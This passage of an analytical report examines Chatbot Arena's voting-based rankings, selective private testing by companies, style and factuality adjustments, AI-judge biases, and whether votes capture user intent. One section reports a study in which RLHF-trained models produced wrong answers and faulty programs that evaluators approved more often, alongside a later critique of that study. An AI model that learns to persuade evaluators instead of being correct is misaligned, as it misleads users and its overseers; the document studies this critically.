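It is less clear whether ties spoil the ranking. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, found that plain Bradley-Terry did poorly when most comparisons were ties. In one test, nine programs labelled online comments as toxic or not, and 88% of comparisons were ties because both programs gave equally correct labels. The resulting scores were hard to tell apart and took many comparisons to stabilize.

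Levtsov and Ustalov got a more encouraging result for generated text. When they randomly changed up to half of all outcomes to ties, the Bradley-Terry ranking still had a correlation of 0.8 with a ranking by absolute scores. Arena's share of ties is below half on either count. However, they warned that the result depends on how close the systems are, and theirs were much further apart than the models at the top of Arena's table. Counting ties as half-wins is therefore probably adequate for a rough ranking, but a poor basis for predicting how often two leading systems will seem equally good.

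### What a score means when the model is wrong

Bradley-Terry scores can still be defended despite these failures. As long as the votes link all the systems together, one set of scores fits the votes best, even when the formula is wrong. If raters compare every pair equally often, those scores rank the systems by total wins. The ranking is then a sensible guide to which system would win most often against the others on the list, with these raters and these requests.

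Each of the three systems in the cycle at the start of this section wins half of its comparisons, so equal scores summarize their overall win rates correctly, even though they give wrong predictions for individual pairs. That summary may be the most useful one available to someone who wants one general-purpose chatbot and whose habits resemble those of Arena's visitors.

The ranking depends on which other systems are on the list. If the same cycle includes a second, identical copy of B, with 100 comparisons for every pair, A has 160 wins out of 300 because it beats both copies. Each B has 150 wins, and C, which loses to both, has 140. A moves to first place, about 35 points above C, even though C still beats A in 60 of their 100 direct comparisons.

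If the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly right, adding a copy of a model would not change the gaps between the other models' scores. Companies enter closely related models on Arena, such as the three versions of Gemini 4 that IT之家 listed at the top in late November 2026. With more than 400 models in the ranking, a few near-copies probably have little effect on the other models' scores.

### Choosing the best of many results

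This defence works only if the published score comes from all the relevant votes, so it fails if someone measures several versions of a system and publishes only the best result.

Suppose a company privately tests ten variants of a model, all equally good, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 votes per variant on Arena. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant's score will be about 15 points too high by luck. That is roughly the gap between first and third place in Arena's ranking in late November 2026. The expected excess is about 6 points with two variants and about 20 with 27.

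Singh and colleagues sampled battles on Arena between January and March 2025, before the release of Llama 4, and found 27 anonymous models from Meta. Google had ten in the same period, and academic laboratories had none. Companies did not have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped.

The two sides disagreed most sharply about how much a company could gain. The findings box in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Both figures can't be right for the same set-up, because testing more variants should never reduce the gain. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on how widely the variants' scores are spread, and that the critics had chosen this spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests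 and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

Much of the gap between 11 points and 50 or 100 exists because the figures measure different things. With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error is about 6 points, so luck alone would put the top score among 50 equally good variants about 14 points too high, which is close to Arena's figure of 11. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. Luck produces far less spread than that with 3,000 votes each, so most of it would have to come from real differences between the variants.

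As new votes come in, the effect of luck on a model's score fades and real differences remain. LMArena sees it as good that developers can use the site to find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies are instead finding the variant that best suits the site's voters. LMArena's argument about luck is convincing, but it doesn't resolve this worry, which depends on whether the variant those voters prefer is also better elsewhere.

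The critics also ran a small experiment on the live site, submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points each, and Arena replied that a difference of this size is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company can exploit this noise when it can keep the higher score. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

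Vendors could submit dozens of models to Arena, publish the winner's score and keep the rest hidden. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, considered this the most interesting point and was disappointed that Arena's first response skipped it. If the hidden scores were published, outsiders could see how much of a company's success came from repeated attempts.

Arena has since dealt with part of this. Under its current rules, a model that was tested anonymously has a "preliminary" score after release until it gets enough new votes. If Arena pools old and new votes, a 15-point excess from 1,200 private votes falls to about 6 points after 2,000 new ones, and to less than 1 point once the total reaches 20,000. Companies can still test several variants, withdraw them, and receive the results privately. The critics had asked Arena to ban withdrawing scores and to limit the number of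 private variants, for example to three at a time.

### Unequal exposure

Singh and colleagues also objected that Arena showed some companies' models more often than others'. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Over the whole period, OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

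They also disputed the share that went to open models, but mostly because of what each figure counted as open. Arena objected to a figure of about 9% and gave 40.9% instead. The 9% covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues put models whose weights anyone can download at another 29.7%, which brings their total to 38.6%.

Appearing more often narrows a model's confidence interval but does not in itself raise its score, and Arena reweights the votes so that frequent pairs do not dominate. However, a company whose models appear more often also sees more of what users ask, and reweighting can't undo that. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January 2025.

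Singh and colleagues tested the value of such data by training three copies of a small language model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. An AI judge compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 Arena-style requests. The win rate against Llama was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% when it made up 30% of the training data, and 49.9% at 70%. Adding Arena data did not improve scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

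LMArena pointed out that the 500 requests were a fixed test with no human votes, so the result doesn't show that the model would improve as much on the live site. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment still gives some reason to think a company can train a model to suit Arena's requests without making it better at other things.

### How few votes decide first place

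The top two scores are so close that small changes in the data could change their order. IT之家 reported that in the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 points from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1505 points from 72,099 votes.

Removing one win against an opponent of similar strength lowers a system's score by roughly 347 divided by its number of votes. For Fable 5, that is about 0.013 points. Deleting about 160 of its wins (0.6% of its votes) or changing about 80 wins into losses would therefore have erased the two-point lead.

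This worst case assumes that someone picks which votes to remove. Deleting 160 votes at random would hardly move the score, and an attacker would also have to get past the hidden model names and Arena's filters. But even without an attack, a new rule about repeated prompts or later rounds of a conversation could easily change 160 votes out of 27,000, and Arena has changed such rules several times.

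### Who pays for the ranking

Decisions about filters, sampling and private tests matter more because Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service had reached an annual revenue rate of $100 million by June 2026, eight months after launch and more than three times the December level. Revenue depends on usage, so Arena earns more when developers run more evaluations.

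LMArena announced the service in *New Product*, where it promised to evaluate all models by the same method, with no preferential treatment, and to keep important data sets public. It has published its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check much of its work, but they can't check the scores of variants that companies tested and withdrew.

None of the evidence above shows that Arena has raised a customer's score in return for payment. The critics have a commercial interest too. Several of them, including the lead author, worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own models to Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its competitors.

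## What moves a vote: presentation, correctness and the choice of judge

Even if Arena published every private test, its scores would measure only what voters reward. The evidence suggests that voters reward a mixture of correctness, length and friendliness, and that they notice presentation more reliably than they notice mistakes.

### Crowd votes against expert votes

The best early evidence in favour of crowd votes is a check Chiang and colleagues reported in 2024. They had graduate students at Berkeley rejudge 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, and a similar sample between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The students did not know which model had written which answer, and they looked up facts with a search engine. Users' votes agreed with a student's verdict 72% to 83% of the time. Two students agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pair of models and 90% on the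 other.

Much of this agreement could have arisen by chance, because GPT-4 Turbo was much the stronger model in both pairs and won nearly 80% of its comparisons on the site. Two people who each picked it 78% of the time, without reading anything, would agree in about 66% of cases. Users covered roughly a fifth to a half of the distance between this chance level and perfect agreement, and the students covered 40% to 70%. The votes clearly contained information about quality, but a good deal less than careful checking did. Chiang and colleagues attribute the shortfall mostly to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

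*Style Over Substance* (2025), a study of crowd, expert and AI raters, similarly found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained bad grammar. To correct this, it proposed a separate Elo score for each quality, including accuracy. Separate scores improved the AI judge's verdicts, particularly on facts, but made no significant difference to the crowd's. One plausible reason is that the crowd had not noticed the errors, so a separate question about accuracy would not have helped.

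### Style as an extra term

If voters like long, well-formatted answers, a system can gain points by producing them. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, dealt with this by adding style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ + γz)

Here z measures how much the two answers differ in some feature, and γ, which the regression estimates along with the scores, measures how much voters care about it. For length, z is the difference divided by the total:

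z = (length of i's answer − length of j's answer) / (length of i's answer + length of j's answer)

A difference of 20 tokens (word fragments) gives a z of 0.33 when the two answers are 40 and 20 tokens long, but only 0.02 when they are 520 and 500 tokens long. Three more terms of the same kind cover headings, bold text and lists.

Suppose X beats Y 55% of the time, a lead of 35 Elo points, and X's answers are usually about twice as long. If γ is 0.6, the extra length accounts for 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.2 on the model's scale, or 35 points, so the adjustment would put X and Y level. The regression can separate the effect of length from that of the systems because each system's answers vary in length, so the data include comparisons of the same two systems at different relative lengths.

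Length had by far the largest effect on Arena's votes. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emojis and a five-step scale of tone from very negative to very positive, which is close to a measure of flattery. The data company Scale AI runs a rival ranking that also adjusts for loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), since people may mark down an answer that keeps them waiting.

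One objection to adjusting scores for style is that clear presentation is part of quality. A recipe is easier to follow as a numbered list, and some questions need a long answer. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang accept part of this objection. Their analysis is observational, and they give the example of an answer that may be both longer and better because it sets out its reasoning. In that case the adjustment removes credit that the system deserved. It can also remove too little, because any aspect of style that it doesn't measure still affects the score. Randomised trials, in which voters see the same content at different lengths, would be a much better test, and the researchers said they planned to run some.

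Some evidence suggests that adjusting for length helps when the judge is an AI. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied a similar correction to a benchmark in which a language model picks the winner. The corrected results matched Arena's ranking more closely on average, and developers could gain less by making a model wordier. The match probably improved because the AI judge had favored length even more than Arena's voters, who also favor it.

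A company that will dictate the format of every answer should probably use the adjusted score. Someone who will use the chatbot in its default format has less reason to, unless voters are choosing long answers without reading them to the end.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta showed how high a company could rank by tuning a model for votes. According to its Llama 4 announcement, which Willison reproduced, an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model scored 1417 points on LMArena, which put it second. The Maverick that Meta released for download was a different model, and it came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

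LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version of Meta's model, whose answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference", and that LMArena's rules were changing. Singh and colleagues later noted that there had been no guarantee that the model in the public ranking was the one customers could get.

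With the style adjustment on, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth. It would probably have fallen much further if the adjustment had removed everything the tuning added. Tone and emojis, which the original four features do not count, may explain some of the remaining advantage, but the two versions may also have differed in substance. The Decoder cautioned that score differences between models were often marginal, so a fall of 30 places can reflect a smaller difference than it seems to.

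The released model scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was in wide use at the time, on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from standard exams. But it did badly on a test of how well models follow long stories, scoring 28.1% at 120,000 tokens against 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers could not have guessed either result from the rankings of second and 32nd.

### Checking the claims

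Adjusting for style addresses correctness only indirectly, by removing things that might hide errors. In July 2026 Arena published *Factuality in the Arena*, which looked for errors directly.

Arena draws comparisons at random and breaks each answer into single claims. It keeps claims that are objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web, such as "The current president of the US is 82 years old", and drops opinions, such as how well the president is doing. AI agents then search for evidence and give each claim a probability of being true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using claims it has already checked, so that claims rated at 80% should turn out true about 80% of the time. The answer with the higher average probability wins on facts, and a wider margin counts as a stronger win.

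The agents checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 comparisons in the text ranking and 40,000 in the search ranking, where models can look things up. They rated 87% of the text claims and 89% of the search claims as true.

On average, a text answer contained five checkable claims, of which about 0.65 were false, and a search answer contained nearly ten, of which about 1.1 were false. If errors fell at random, half of all text answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. The real share is probably lower, because an answer that gets one thing wrong is likely to get related things wrong. Models were most accurate on mathematical tasks and least accurate on legal and government ones.

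Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between the score from votes and the score from facts. Most of the models that voters ranked highest lost points as facts counted for more. The pattern differed by company:

- **Up or level:** OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models.
- **Down or level:** Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models.
- **Sharply down:** Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1.

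Nearly every company's models had become more popular with voters over time, but only OpenAI's had also become steadily more accurate. Google's most accurate models were still the older Gemini 2.5 ones. Grok 4.1 was much less accurate than Grok 4, although later versions recovered.

Arena offers two plausible reasons why the correlation is weak. A model that refuses to say anything informative makes no false claims but loses votes, and a long answer full of factual claims can look thorough and win votes even if some of the claims are wrong. Still, a weak correlation across models does not prove that voters ignore errors. If the leading models differ little in accuracy, other qualities will decide most votes, even among voters who check the facts. A more direct test would measure how often voters chose the more accurate of the two answers.

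The measure averages over claims, so an answer with two true claims scores higher than one with 19 true and one false. It also weights all errors equally, so a wrong date counts as much as a wrong dose. It can miss faulty reasoning and code that doesn't run, unless they involve a claim that someone could look up.

The checkers are also AI systems. Arena argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts, which is fair when the alternative is a user verifying ten claims by hand. But correcting the probabilities only makes them right on average. If the checkers tend to believe the same falsehoods as one company's models, perhaps because both rely on the same web pages, that company's models will still look more accurate than they are.

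### One score from votes and facts

Arena combines the two kinds of evidence by fitting a single set of scores to both. The fit minimises

(1 − w) × (penalty on votes) + w × (penalty on facts)

plus a small penalty on extreme scores. Both main penalties are the cross-entropy of an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, and w is the weight on facts. The only new ingredient is the result of a comparison on facts, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1:

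result for A = σ((average truth of A − average truth of B) / T)

The constant T controls how far a given gap moves the result from a tie. If T were 0.1, an answer averaging 95% would get 0.73 of a win over one averaging 85%. Arena sets T so that these results vary about as much as the votes do. Otherwise the weight would mean little, because a large T would push every result towards a tie.

The default w is 25%, although Arena launched the adjustment as an option that users have to switch on. Suppose X gets 60% of the votes against Y but 40% of the result on facts. If these are the only two systems and each penalty is averaged over its own comparisons, the fit predicts that X wins 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55% of the time. X's lead shrinks from 70 points to 35, a change larger than the gap between first and tenth place in the November 2026 text ranking.

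Arena says that with accuracy weighted at 25%, an inaccurate model will be essentially unable to lead the ranking, as will an accurate but unhelpful one. That may well be right. But the 25% is a judgment about how much accuracy matters. A hospital might want 80%, and more votes can't show which weight is correct.

Answers that contain no checkable claims need special rules:

| Which answers make checkable claims | Result on facts |
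|---|---|
| Both | A win whose strength depends on the gap |
| One, and its claims are true on the whole | Tie |
| One, and its claims are false on the whole | Loss for the answer that made them |
| Neither | None, but the vote still counts |

A refusal therefore ties with an accurate and useful answer, and beats a false one. Arena relies on the votes to lower the scores of models that say too little. About 24% of text comparisons fall into the last row. Because there is less data on facts, the confidence intervals widen as w rises.

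### What sways an AI judge

Unlike Arena's fact-checking agents, AI judges usually stand in for the voter. Developers use them heavily because they cost far less than people. In October 2026, Google published advice on auditing them. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google warned AI judges can favour longer answers, change their verdict when the options swap places, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, miss unsafe or incorrect outputs, and score related models too generously.

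These faults differ a lot in size. Soumik tested five models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as judges in *Judging the Judges*. Their style bias, which mostly favoured formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while the effect of order never exceeded 0.04. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When one answer was cut off partway, each model picked the complete one at least 88% of the time.

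A preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University seems to contradict the result for GPT-4o. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), changing the length of answers reversed that model's choice 36.6% of the time, and rewriting them as comprehensive lists reversed it 39.4% of the time. Both results can be true if added length helps an answer in some cases and hurts it in others. Length would then change many verdicts while the average bias stayed near zero. Some verdicts would also reverse if the judge saw the same pair twice, so the figures are easiest to interpret alongside the reversal rate for unchanged pairs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer judges may be more consistent.

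*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that the judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following.

Order is the easiest of these problems to deal with. Many researchers randomise which answer comes first, which stops order from favouring either system but still pulls the win rate towards 50%. Suppose a judge would pick X 70% of the time without order bias, but coming first adds 1 to an answer's Bradley-Terry score on the log-odds scale. X then wins 86% of comparisons when it comes first and 46% when it comes second, for an average of 66%. Running each pair in both orders also reveals which verdicts depend on the order. Arena's adjustment for the left-hand position shows that people have order bias too.

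### Judges and their own answers

A model may rate its own answers highly because it is biased towards them or because they are good. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier studies for confusing the two. They used expert human ratings as a baseline to measure judges' bias towards their own outputs and those of models from the same family.

Arena also used people as the baseline when it reported, in September 2026, that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. The 70% is a relative increase, so if people chose a model's answer in 40% of comparisons, a judge that followed the average would choose its own in 68%. On the Elo scale, that turns a deficit of 70 points into a lead of 131. Because the baseline is human votes, the gap can't be explained by judges writing answers that voters also prefer. The judge may still sometimes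 be right and the voters wrong, for example about a fact the voters didn't check.

The size of the effect varies. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character shifted the scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. This doesn't conflict with the Arena result, because stories are very different material from Arena's requests. A simple precaution is to use a judge from a company that has no model in the comparison, or several judges from different companies.

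### Judges that imitate the crowd

Using many judges can produce rankings close to those based on human judgments. In *Decentralized Arena* (2026), language models compared pairs of one another's answers, and the resulting ranking of 66 models correlated up to 97% with human judgments.

Arena has trained a model on millions of its own votes. The model gives each answer a single number and predicts the likely vote from the difference between two answers' numbers. In July 2026 Arena reported that the model predicted people's votes 8% to 10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Arena also trained a version on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. Its ranking of those models correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes, and when two models were more than 10 points apart, it picked the right one over 90% of the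 time.

A ranking can be this accurate even if many of the verdicts behind it are wrong, because random errors cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But a judge that predicts votes perfectly will reward length and overlook false claims as often as the voters do. It produces the same score more cheaply, but it can't be used to check whether the voters were right.

### Comparing programs and marking them

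Computer programs allow a cleaner test of AI judges, because hidden tests show which programs work. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs of programs, each pair written for the same olympiad-style problem, with one program that passed the tests and one that failed. When the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two programs and picked the one more likely to pass, it was right 86.2% of the time. When it marked each program alone as correct or incorrect, it got both marks right for only 59.2% of the pairs. The same model had written all the programs, so any preference the judge had for its own work could not have favored either program in a pair.

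When the judge marked programs one at a time, nearly all its errors came from accepting faulty ones. It accepted 96.4% of the working programs but rejected only 62.2% of the faulty ones. Seeing a working program next to a faulty one apparently made the fault easier to spot.

The gap of 27 percentage points overstates the advantage, because the two tasks are not equally hard. Guessing gets a comparison right half the time, but gets two separate marks right only a quarter of the time. A fairer test turns the separate marks into a choice by picking the program with the better mark and tossing a coin if the marks are equal. From the published figures, this method would choose correctly about 79% of the time. The advantage of comparing is then about seven points, which is still useful.

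Comparisons also took fewer judgments. Zhou and colleagues tried to pick a working program from 20 candidates for each of the 64 hardest problems. About 40 comparisons per problem, combined into Bradley-Terry scores, found a working program 23% of the time, while 280 single marks per problem found one 26% of the time. Their full method also rewrites the programs in response to the judge's criticisms, and its final choice worked for 50% of the problems. The best alternative based on single marks, which had its own rounds of rewriting, reached 41%.

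The method did worse where right answers are harder to establish. On 82 exam questions from many fields, accuracy fell from 58.5% to 54.3% after two rounds of judging and rewriting. It rose from 56% to 61% in mathematics but fell from 75% to 50% in the humanities and social sciences. That last group had only eight questions, so the size of the fall means little. Its direction does fit Zhou and colleagues' explanation that repeated selection helps when the judge can tell right from wrong, but otherwise adds to the judge's mistakes with each round.

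## Whether a preferred output is the one the user meant

In their study, Zhou and colleagues used hidden tests to determine which program worked. But an ordinary request often leaves out part of what the user wants, so a voter who ignores length and formatting can still pick an output that doesn't do what the user meant.

### Intent alignment

In 2018 Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems from human feedback, proposed calling a system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He later used the more specific term "intent alignment", for example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

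The definition concerns what a system is trying to do, not whether it succeeds. In one of Christiano's examples, an assistant buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned but mistaken, and knowing more about the employer would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Conversely, a system that aims only at good ratings could bring oranges every day without being aligned, as long as oranges earn good ratings.

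Christiano conceded that the definition is imprecise, because it is unclear what counts as "trying" for an AI system, and "what the person wants" is even harder to define. It is easier to ask how well a single output serves what the person meant. Votes might measure this without anyone having to determine what the system was trying to do.

### Four things a vote can reflect

Suppose a shop owner has a mailing list on which many customers appear two or three times. The owner asks for a program that merges entries with the same email address. Program X keeps the newest entry for each address and prints a tidy, coloured summary. Program Y also keeps the newest entry, but if any of a customer's entries is marked "unsubscribed", it marks the merged entry that way too. Y prints one plain line when it finishes. The owner tries both on ten sample customers, none of whom has unsubscribed, and both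 produce the same clean list.

The owner never mentioned unsubscribed customers, but certainly doesn't want to send them the newsletter. Program X will send it to anyone who unsubscribed under an older entry.

| What the vote reflects | Which program it favours |
|---|---|
| The literal request | Neither, since both merge the entries |
| What the owner meant | Y, which respects the opt-outs |
| What pleases at first sight | X, which has the nicer summary |
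| What the owner would endorse after using the program | Y, once X has brought in complaints |

In this case, what the owner meant and what the owner would endorse later favour the same program, but they can differ. Both programs merge the records of a married couple who share an email address, as the owner intended. A month later, when one spouse asks about an order, the owner may wish the program had kept their records separate. Using an output can reveal what people wanted all along, but it can also change what they want. A later verdict is therefore an imperfect measure of the original intention, although it is probably the better guide to which program to keep.

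A vote for X or Y doesn't record which of these considerations decided it. To get from "Y won" to "the system behind Y is better aligned with its users" takes four premises:

1. The rater knows what the user meant.
2. The rater can see whether each output meets that intention.
3. The rater votes on that ground.
4. The output shows what the system was trying to do.

### Knowing what the user meant

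The best support for the first premise is that on sites like Arena, the voter wrote the request. The shop owner knows what the list is for, so nobody else can better judge which program fits.

Hired annotators and AI judges usually have only the text to tell them what the user meant. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people recruited online compare pairs of AI answers from a public data set that developers use for training. Their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The data set's researchers and annotators had agreed with each other 63% of the time. Differences in taste and carelessness must explain some of the disagreement, but agreement this low is a poor result if the labels are supposed to identify what the user wanted.

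A deeper objection is that people may have no settled intention. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often answer without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot from whatever cues are available. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

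These judgments were about harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues say the problem is common for questions of value. It should matter less for the mailing list, where the owner has a definite but unspoken need. Someone who asks for a wedding toast is in between, and may learn what they want only by reading two candidates. The vote then helps to form their intention, so it can't be a report of an earlier one.

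### Votes with the target in view

One way around the problem is to show raters the intended result. Virdi and Pu (2026) did this in *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation*, using web page layouts made of labelled boxes, with no colour or real content. Participants saw a target layout and typed instructions to Claude Opus 4.8 over several turns until its page came close enough. Afterwards, 19 raters saw a target beside two of these attempts and chose the closer one. Five targets with five attempts each gave 50 pairs. Each target also had a check pair that included an empty, broken page, and all 19 raters did well enough on these to stay in the study.

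Two raters agreed 89.1% of the time on average, though the typical judgment took only three seconds. That agreement rate is near the top of the range for the Berkeley students who looked up facts before judging Arena answers. However, many pairs were easy to judge. Always picking the attempt from the later turn would have matched 75.8% of the votes. The analysis also left out ties, which made up more than a fifth of the total, judging by the number of comparisons per rater.

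Virdi and Pu then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the 718 remaining votes. Instead of giving each system a score, they built each layout's score from features that a computer can measure against the target:

P(rater picks a over b) = σ(Σₖ wₖ(aₖ − bₖ))

Here aₖ is how well layout a does on feature k, in standard deviations, and the fit estimates the weight wₖ. The final model uses five of the original 14 features. The odds below for each feature are for a layout that is one standard deviation better than the other on that feature and equal on the rest.

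| Feature | Weight | Odds of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the target's boxes that are present | 4.59 | 98 to 1 |
| Height-to-width proportions of the boxes | 1.62 | 5 to 1 |
| Order of the boxes across and down the page | 0.70 | 2 to 1 |
| Missing boxes spread evenly across groups | 0.40 | 3 to 2 |
| Height of the boxes relative to the page | about 0 | even |

When one rater was left out of the fit, the model predicted 88.3% of that rater's votes. This is almost as high as the agreement between raters, so the five features seem to capture nearly everything the raters had in common. But the model had already learned from other raters' votes on the same 50 pairs of layouts, so it might do worse on a new target.

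This is good evidence that votes can track an intention when raters can see it. But the conditions were close to ideal, because the raters knew the purpose, every fault was visible on the page, and a layout of black-and-white boxes has little visual appeal to distract them.

The other half of the study suggests how much information is lost when a rater can't see the target. Virdi and Pu used the fitted model to score finished pages on a scale where 1 means identical to the target. Pages built from people's instructions averaged 0.749, while pages built from Claude Opus 5's instructions averaged about 0.93. The largest difference was in the proportions of the boxes. People wrote things like "a tad bigger", and the published examples of their instructions contain no exact measurements. They could not fully describe the intended page even while looking at it, and an outside rater would normally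 have had only their description to judge from.

Only six people's sessions qualified for this comparison, and nobody voted on the pages that Claude Opus 5 had guided. About 12% of the pages that AI models guided had better proportions than any page the raters had judged, so their scores are extrapolations. Virdi and Pu describe the result as exploratory.

### Seeing whether the output meets the intention

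The shop owner knows that unsubscribed customers should stay unsubscribed, but can't find the fault in program X by testing it on ten customers who never unsubscribed. Seeing two outputs side by side sometimes helps, as it did for the AI judge comparing working and faulty programs in Zhou and colleagues' study. It would help here only if the owner noticed Y's extra rule and wondered why X lacked it.

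The best-known evidence against the second premise comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more correct or only more convincing. In RLHF, a developer collects human judgments of outputs, trains a "reward model" to predict them, and then trains the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

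The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a small language model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

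Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. The clearest effect was on wrong outputs:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model based on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model based on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
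| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programs resemble the mailing-list case. Before training, a faulty program usually failed an evaluator's first test. After training, faulty programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one example, the program written after training passed only 26.8% of the task's full set of tests, while the one written before training passed 58.3% but was easier to recognize as faulty.

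A later check seriously weakened the study's explanation. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the study's code had cut the stories so short during training that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all. The language model could not learn the right answer and was not rewarded for finding it, so it could improve its reward only by sounding persuasive.

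Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Arena votes with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the pattern of rising reward with falling accuracy disappeared. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

The table still records real people approving wrong outputs, which is decent evidence that evaluators with little time can miss well-disguised errors. The stories ran to about 5,000 tokens, which few people could read in three minutes. The results are weak evidence, though, that normal RLHF produces such outputs. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in practice.

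Evaluators in the study also judged one output at a time, and they might have noticed some of the errors if they had seen a correct answer next to the wrong one.

### Voting on that ground

People who bring a real task to a chatbot presumably want it done, which is the simplest reason to think they vote for the output that does it. OpenAI's statement that a thumbs-down in ChatGPT usually means something went wrong supports the same view.

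Wu's experiment casts doubt on asking raters for their reasons as a check on their preferences. After participants chose between two AI answers, a page showed them the chosen answer and asked them to justify the choice. In a fifth of the trials, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star but, after the swap, praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

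The experiment undermines the use of written reasons to find out why people voted as they did, but it does not show that their votes were arbitrary. Participants had voted before the swap, on unfamiliar answers to questions they had not asked, and they could no longer see both answers. Some of their justifications fitted the answer they had originally chosen.

AI judges' results varied on a similar test. Wu calmly and falsely told 15 models that they had picked the other answer. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its first reply contained only its choice, with no reasoning to look back at.

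### Answers that flatter

More worryingly, people may vote for answers that agree with them. Researchers call excessive agreement and flattery "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reported three experiments, two of them first published in 2025, with 2,405 people in the United States.

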